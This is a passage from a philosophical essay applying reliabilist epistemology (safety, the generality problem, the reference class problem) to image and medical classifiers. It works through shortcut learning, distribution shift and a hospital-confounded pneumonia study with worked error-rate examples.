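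Conee and Feldman worry that a reliabilist will first decide whether a belief is justified and then pick a description to match. They compare this to explaining the result of a horse race by saying that the winner was a suitable type of horse. They argue that a real solution has to follow a general principle, give defensible verdicts and stay true to reliabilism. The last condition excludes types such as "belief based on adequate evidence", because the verdict would then depend on the quality of the evidence rather than on reliability. It would also exclude describing the classifier's method as "answering for the wrong reason".

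They look for a principle in common sense, science and context, and conclude that the prospects are "worse than bleak". In one of their examples, which is close to a shortcut, Jones judges the theme of a philosophy article by reading only its last paragraph. His habit is always the same, but he is justified only when that paragraph states the theme clearly. One might similarly say that the grass rule justifies its answers about pastures but not about the zoo's lawns, although Jones has the relevant difference on the page, whereas the grass may look the same in both places.

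Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, thinks psychology can supply the principle. On his view, two beliefs come from the same type of process if the same step-by-step procedure produced them, with the same values for any general psychological variable that affects how the procedure runs, such as attention or mood. The procedure is more specific than the task. For example, looking up the product of two numbers in a table and calculating it by repeated addition are different procedures, even when they give the same result.

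Lyons wrote about people, but his proposal also suits a classifier well. The grass rule and a rule that recognises udders may give the same outputs on a thousand photographs, but they are different procedures, so we shouldn't describe them both as "classifying photographs like these". The grass rule also runs the same way at home and at the zoo. We therefore have a principled reason to describe its method as answering by grass, without dividing it by location.

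The proposal is harder to apply to a trained network that uses several features. In one sense, such a network follows the same procedure for every image, because it always does the same kind of arithmetic with the same weights. On that description, a classifier that is always right when it responds to a black-and-white hide and right half the time when it responds to grass would have a single rate of correct answers covering both cases. Lyons mentions that psychologists distinguish two routes to reading a word aloud, looking the word up and converting its spelling into sounds. If researchers could separate a network's routes in the same way, we could assess each one separately. But some networks have units that respond to the target in one image and to the cue in another, which makes a clean separation unlikely.

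Other theories of knowledge don't obviously escape the problem. Safety concerns beliefs formed on the same basis, so we have to say what counts as the same basis. Lyons notes that Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge also depends on an underdeveloped notion of a method. Michael Bishop has argued that every theory of justification needs a solution to it. Conee (2013) replied in *The specificity of the generality problem* by describing a form of the problem specific to process reliabilism.

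For the pure grass rule, then, how to describe the method is the easier choice. Lyons deliberately leaves open which surroundings count. He asks whether a process is reliable beside some rocks if it yields mostly true beliefs there but not a few feet away, and what we should say if it began to fail only a few miles away, or on another planet. Reliabilists have proposed judging a process by the environment where someone uses it, by normal environments, or by the environment it was designed for. For the cow classifier, these could be the zoo, ordinary farmland, and anywhere a cow might stand.

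### Near in pixels and near in the world

Vandenburgh gives two reasons why we can't measure nearness by treating images as lists of numbers and calculating the distance between them. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, nearly every pixel of the X-ray might be different, but that possibility is very close to what actually happened. And if a hacker had altered a healthy patient's scan to match a Covid patient's exactly, the distance between the two images would be zero, although a great deal would have had to happen differently.

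Hornischer proves that any fixed distance faces a further difficulty. Suppose a long series of tiny changes could turn a photograph of a cow into one of a camel, with a realistic image at every step. Suppose also that an output counts as robust only if it stays the same for every image within a certain distance, and that each step is smaller than that distance. If the output "cow" is always robust, it must stay the same after the first step, then after the second, and so on until the image shows a camel. The only classifiers whose outputs are always robust are therefore those that never change their output.

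Hornischer points out that nearly any ordinary network passes automatically if the distance can shrink for images near the boundary between two labels. He finds a probabilistic definition more promising. It requires the same output for more than some share, such as 70%, of alternatives drawn at random, with similar ones more likely to be drawn. This defines robustness, not safety, but it resembles how Vandenburgh decides whether a SARS patient is a nearby possibility.

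### Drawing another case or replacing the animal

Vandenburgh uses two measures of nearness. For distribution shift he draws another case from the local mix, and for shortcuts he keeps the background and replaces the animal. The two measures disagree about the grass rule. The table assumes that we may ignore errors with a probability of up to 10%:

| Where the classifier is used | Drawing another "cow" answer | Replacing the cow with a camel |
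|---|---|---|
| Pastures where no one keeps camels | 0% wrong: safe | unsafe |
| The home distribution | 5% wrong: safe | unsafe |
| A zoo with as many camels as cows on its lawns | 50% wrong: unsafe | unsafe |

The surroundings matter only on the first measure, the one the fake-barn reading needs. Vandenburgh describes the alternatives in both cases as "similar", which raises the question of whether a single principle supports both measures.

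The replacement test needs a restriction in any case. If we may replace a barn with a façade that looks just like it, Henry's belief fails the test in every district, and the test implies that nobody ever knows a barn by looking. The façade keeps the barn's look, even though that look normally comes from the barn. When a camel replaces a cow, the hump and long neck replace the udder, and only the pasture stays. So a sensible version of the test would let everything that depends on the target change with it, and keep the rest fixed.

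That distinction is causal, as in Vandenburgh's theory of causal safety, which excuses improbable errors only where a causal connection links the fact with the evidence. He refers to this theory in his notes on both measures, so he probably intends it as their common principle. Covid is causally connected to its signs, so an error about a SARS patient would count only where SARS is common. An error about a warbler over water would count everywhere, because the water has no causal connection to which bird is there.

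This answer is elegant, but it depends on how we set up the causal model. Suppose we use one variable for the patient's disease, with the values "Covid", "SARS" and "neither", and say that either infection damages the lungs. In this model SARS is another value of the disease variable that fits the evidence, and a SARS patient involves no error in any causal connection, because SARS damages lungs in its normal way. Vandenburgh's definition then makes SARS relevant even if only one flagged patient in a million has it, so no Covid diagnosis from this detector is causally safe anywhere. We could get the same result for Henry by using a variable with the values "barn", "façade" and "nothing".

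Vandenburgh avoids this result for barns and sheep by treating anything else that causes the same appearance as abnormal. That seems right for a papier-mâché barn, but SARS is as normal a cause of lung damage as Covid. If we called SARS abnormal where it is rare, we would also have to call a camel on grass abnormal, at least in the home distribution. We could then ignore the camel and call the answer "cow" safe at home.

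So one principle can support both measures only if something other than rarity makes SARS an interference and the camel an independent possibility. The camel's independence is hard to defend, because farmers graze cows on grass.

Pritchard's theory suggests a different solution, since it already has two conditions. Drawing another case would test for safety, and replacing the animal would test whether the classifier's competence explains its success. Neither Pritchard nor Vandenburgh proposes pairing the tests with the conditions in this way, but it would explain why the same answer can pass one test and fail the other. The replacement test could not be a strict requirement for knowledge, because Pritchard says that Ernie, who drops his rubbish down the chute, knows it has reached the basement, even though he would still believe this if it had snagged.

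### How large is the neighbourhood?

If we draw another case, we have to decide where to draw it from. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Buchholz (2023) explains in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* that an individual belongs to several classes at once, and the statistics may differ from one class to the next. For example, a photograph from the zoo is also from its county and from the whole country.

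Vandenburgh's lenient verdict on the clock that an enemy leaves alone depends on which cases he samples. In one version, the enemy interferes with that clock 99 times in 100. Vandenburgh can still say that someone who reads the clock knows the time, because he samples from all the clocks nearby. If he sampled only this clock on many days, the chance of interference would be 99%.

We can treat the zoo the same way. Suppose its county has 99 pasture cameras and one zoo camera, each taking 1,000 photographs. The pasture cameras have the home mix, so they produce 49,500 "cow" answers, of which 2,475 are wrong. The zoo camera produces another 1,000, of which 500 are wrong. Across the county, 5.9% of "cow" answers are wrong, compared with 50% at the zoo. If we can ignore error rates below 10%, the zoo's correct answers are safe when we sample from the county and unsafe when we sample from the zoo.

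Sampling from the zoo seems more natural, because its camera will never photograph the pastures. But someone who reads the tampered clock won't look at the other clocks either. Vandenburgh would say that a causal model should describe how clocks work in general, not how this one does. If that is right, it's unclear why the model for the zoo should describe this zoo and not photographs of animals in general.

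### When the hospital predicts the disease

The choice of surroundings also affects how good a real medical model looks. Geirhos and colleagues introduced shortcuts using the example of a network that recognised hospitals. That network comes from a study of pneumonia in chest X-rays by Zech and colleagues (2018), *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. Some of the study's data combined scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (MSH) with scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and pneumonia was far more common in one set than in the other.

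To find out how well a model could score using this difference alone, they built one that ignored the images and gave every patient the pneumonia rate of the hospital system that the scan came from. It scored 0.861 on the combined test set. Like the face classifier's score, this measures ranking, in this case how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Ties count as half, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

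The invented city hospital and village clinic show how a model can score so well without looking at a patient. The hospital has 400 patients with pneumonia and 100 without, and the clinic has 50 with and 450 without. Every patient at the hospital gets a score of 80% and every patient at the clinic gets 10%. There are 450 × 550 = 247,500 ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one:

- In 180,000 pairs, the sick patient is at the hospital and the healthy one at the clinic, so the model ranks them correctly.
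- In 62,500 pairs, both are at the same place, so they tie.
- In 5,000 pairs, the sick patient is at the clinic and the healthy one at the hospital, so the model ranks them wrongly.

The model's score is (180,000 + 31,250) / 247,500, or about 0.85. But within either the hospital or the clinic, the model gives every patient the same score and does no better than guessing. A doctor who works at one of them has no use for a ranking that only distinguishes her patients from those at the other. For her, 0.85 describes the wrong set of cases, although it's accurate for both places together.

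Zech and colleagues also varied how much pneumonia rates differed between the hospital systems in the training data. The more the rates differed, the more the networks exploited the difference, which led to poor performance on scans from elsewhere. The façades in Goldman's story make Henry's method riskier without changing how he sees, but the mix of patients in this experiment also changed the method that the network learned. So we can't always treat the method and the surroundings as separate, because the surroundings in which a network learns partly determine its method.

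Training, testing and using a model at a single hospital isn't enough either. Zech and colleagues point out that a hospital may use some scanners mostly for patients in intensive care and others for outpatients, and that the two groups have different rates of disease. Suppose that 60% of the patients on one scanner have pneumonia and 5% of those on another, and that a network labels every scan from the first "pneumonia" and every scan from the second "healthy". If each scanner handles half of the patients, the network is right 77.5% of the time overall but only 60% on the first scanner, where it can't distinguish between any two patients. So "the local mix" could mean the mix at the hospital, on the ward or on the scanner, and a doctor in intensive care may have good reason to choose the narrowest.

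### A hospital that might install the model

Developers often train a model on data from a few hospitals for use at many. Hornischer cites 2021 work on this by Koh and colleagues, and Vandenburgh cites the same work for the case of animals that turn up in a zoo or someone's backyard. Suppose the detector that confuses SARS with Covid is used at a hospital where SARS is rare. On Monday it correctly diagnoses a patient with Covid. Its owners may later install it at a second hospital, where SARS is common. Could that possibility make Monday's diagnosis unsafe?

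It might do so as soon as the owners plan the move. Vandenburgh says that a model need not be robust to every possible shift, only to those "one expects to encounter in deployment". That standard is sensible for someone deciding whether to buy or install the model, but strange for an answer the model has already given. Suppose the owners agree on Tuesday to install a copy at the second hospital and cancel the plan on Wednesday. It would be odd if the doctor at the first hospital knew her patient's diagnosis on Monday, didn't know it on Tuesday, and knew it again on Wednesday, although nothing about her patients had changed.

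Another view is that the move matters in proportion to how likely it is. This fits the idea that safety depends on the chance of error, and it gives the right result when one computer handles cases from several places. Suppose a central server labels 1,800 photographs from pastures with the home mix and 200 from the zoo, in random order and without information about where each came from. It outputs "cow" for 900 of the pasture photographs, with 45 errors, and for all 200 zoo photographs, with 100 errors. Of its 1,100 "cow" answers, 145 are wrong, or 13.2%. If we can ignore error rates only up to 10%, even its correct answers about pasture photographs are unsafe, because any photograph in the queue could have come from the zoo.

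But the hospital case differs from the server case. If the second hospital installs its own copy, its patients will never appear on the first doctor's screen, even if the plan is certain to go ahead. Unlike Henry, who can be in only one district at a time, the same classifier can run in many places at once. So when we ask what could easily have gone wrong with an answer, the relevant cases are the ones this user could have received, not every case that some copy of the program could have received.

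The third view is that the second hospital matters only once the model is in use there. Many people's verdict on the case where a flat tyre kept the façades from going up supports this view, and so does the full version of Vandenburgh's party example, adapted from Juan Comesaña. The host, Andy, doesn't want John to come. He has asked Judy, who is inviting people, to tell him if John finds out where the party is, so that he can move it. John happens to introduce himself to Judy as Jack, so she tells him the location without alerting Andy, and the party isn't moved. John seems to know where the party will be, although it could very easily have moved.

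Vandenburgh's explanation is that the party didn't move, and that one near-move hardly changes how often people move parties after announcing them. Similarly, a contract that the second hospital nearly signed, or even did sign, would not change how often the detector is wrong at the first hospital.

For answers already given, the third view seems closest to the truth, except that what matters is whether cases of the troublesome kind could have reached this user, not whether the model has moved. Such cases can reach the user without any move if SARS patients begin to arrive at the first hospital. Suppose one flagged patient in 500 has SARS in the first week, one in 50 in the fifth, and one in three in the tenth. Somewhere in those weeks the model's correct diagnoses stop being safe, although the model hasn't changed. When this happens depends on the threshold and on whether we count only this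 week's patients or those of the past few months. Monday's patient, who came before the outbreak, remains correctly and safely diagnosed.

On this view, the model that relies on grass could still give safe answers in its original setting after someone sells a copy to a zoo. Those answers would fail only the replacement test.

The doctors at the second hospital have a different problem, because they must decide whether to rely on the model before it has a record there. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, point out that this decision requires people, and not only the model, to generalise. The model generalises from some scans to others, and its users must then generalise from the places where it has worked to the next one. If a model has held up at nine hospitals out of ten, they can give it a 90% chance at the eleventh only if the eleventh is like the others, which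 is what they are trying to find out.

Spelda and Stritecky argue that nobody can justify this assumption without circularity when conditions may change. They recommend a weaker aim, taken from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. One keeps several methods and gives more weight to those that have done best so far, without having to show that any of them will be reliable. With *m* methods and *n* rounds of prediction, the combination's success rate falls short of the best single method's by at most 1.78 × √(ln *m* / *n*). With four methods, that limit is about 42 percentage points after 25 rounds and about 4 after 2,500. So if each round is a new hospital, the guarantee is of little use for a long time. It also sets no minimum for how good the best method is, and all four might rely on the same metal token.

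The charge of circularity would apply to much more than new hospitals. We can't prove without circularity that tomorrow's patients at the first hospital will be like today's, or that barns will keep looking like barns. A reliabilist will reply that justification doesn't require such a proof, and if so, the first doctor may still have knowledge. That reply doesn't help the doctors at the second hospital decide whether to rely on the model, but they could first run it on their own patients for a while and compare its outputs with an independent test.
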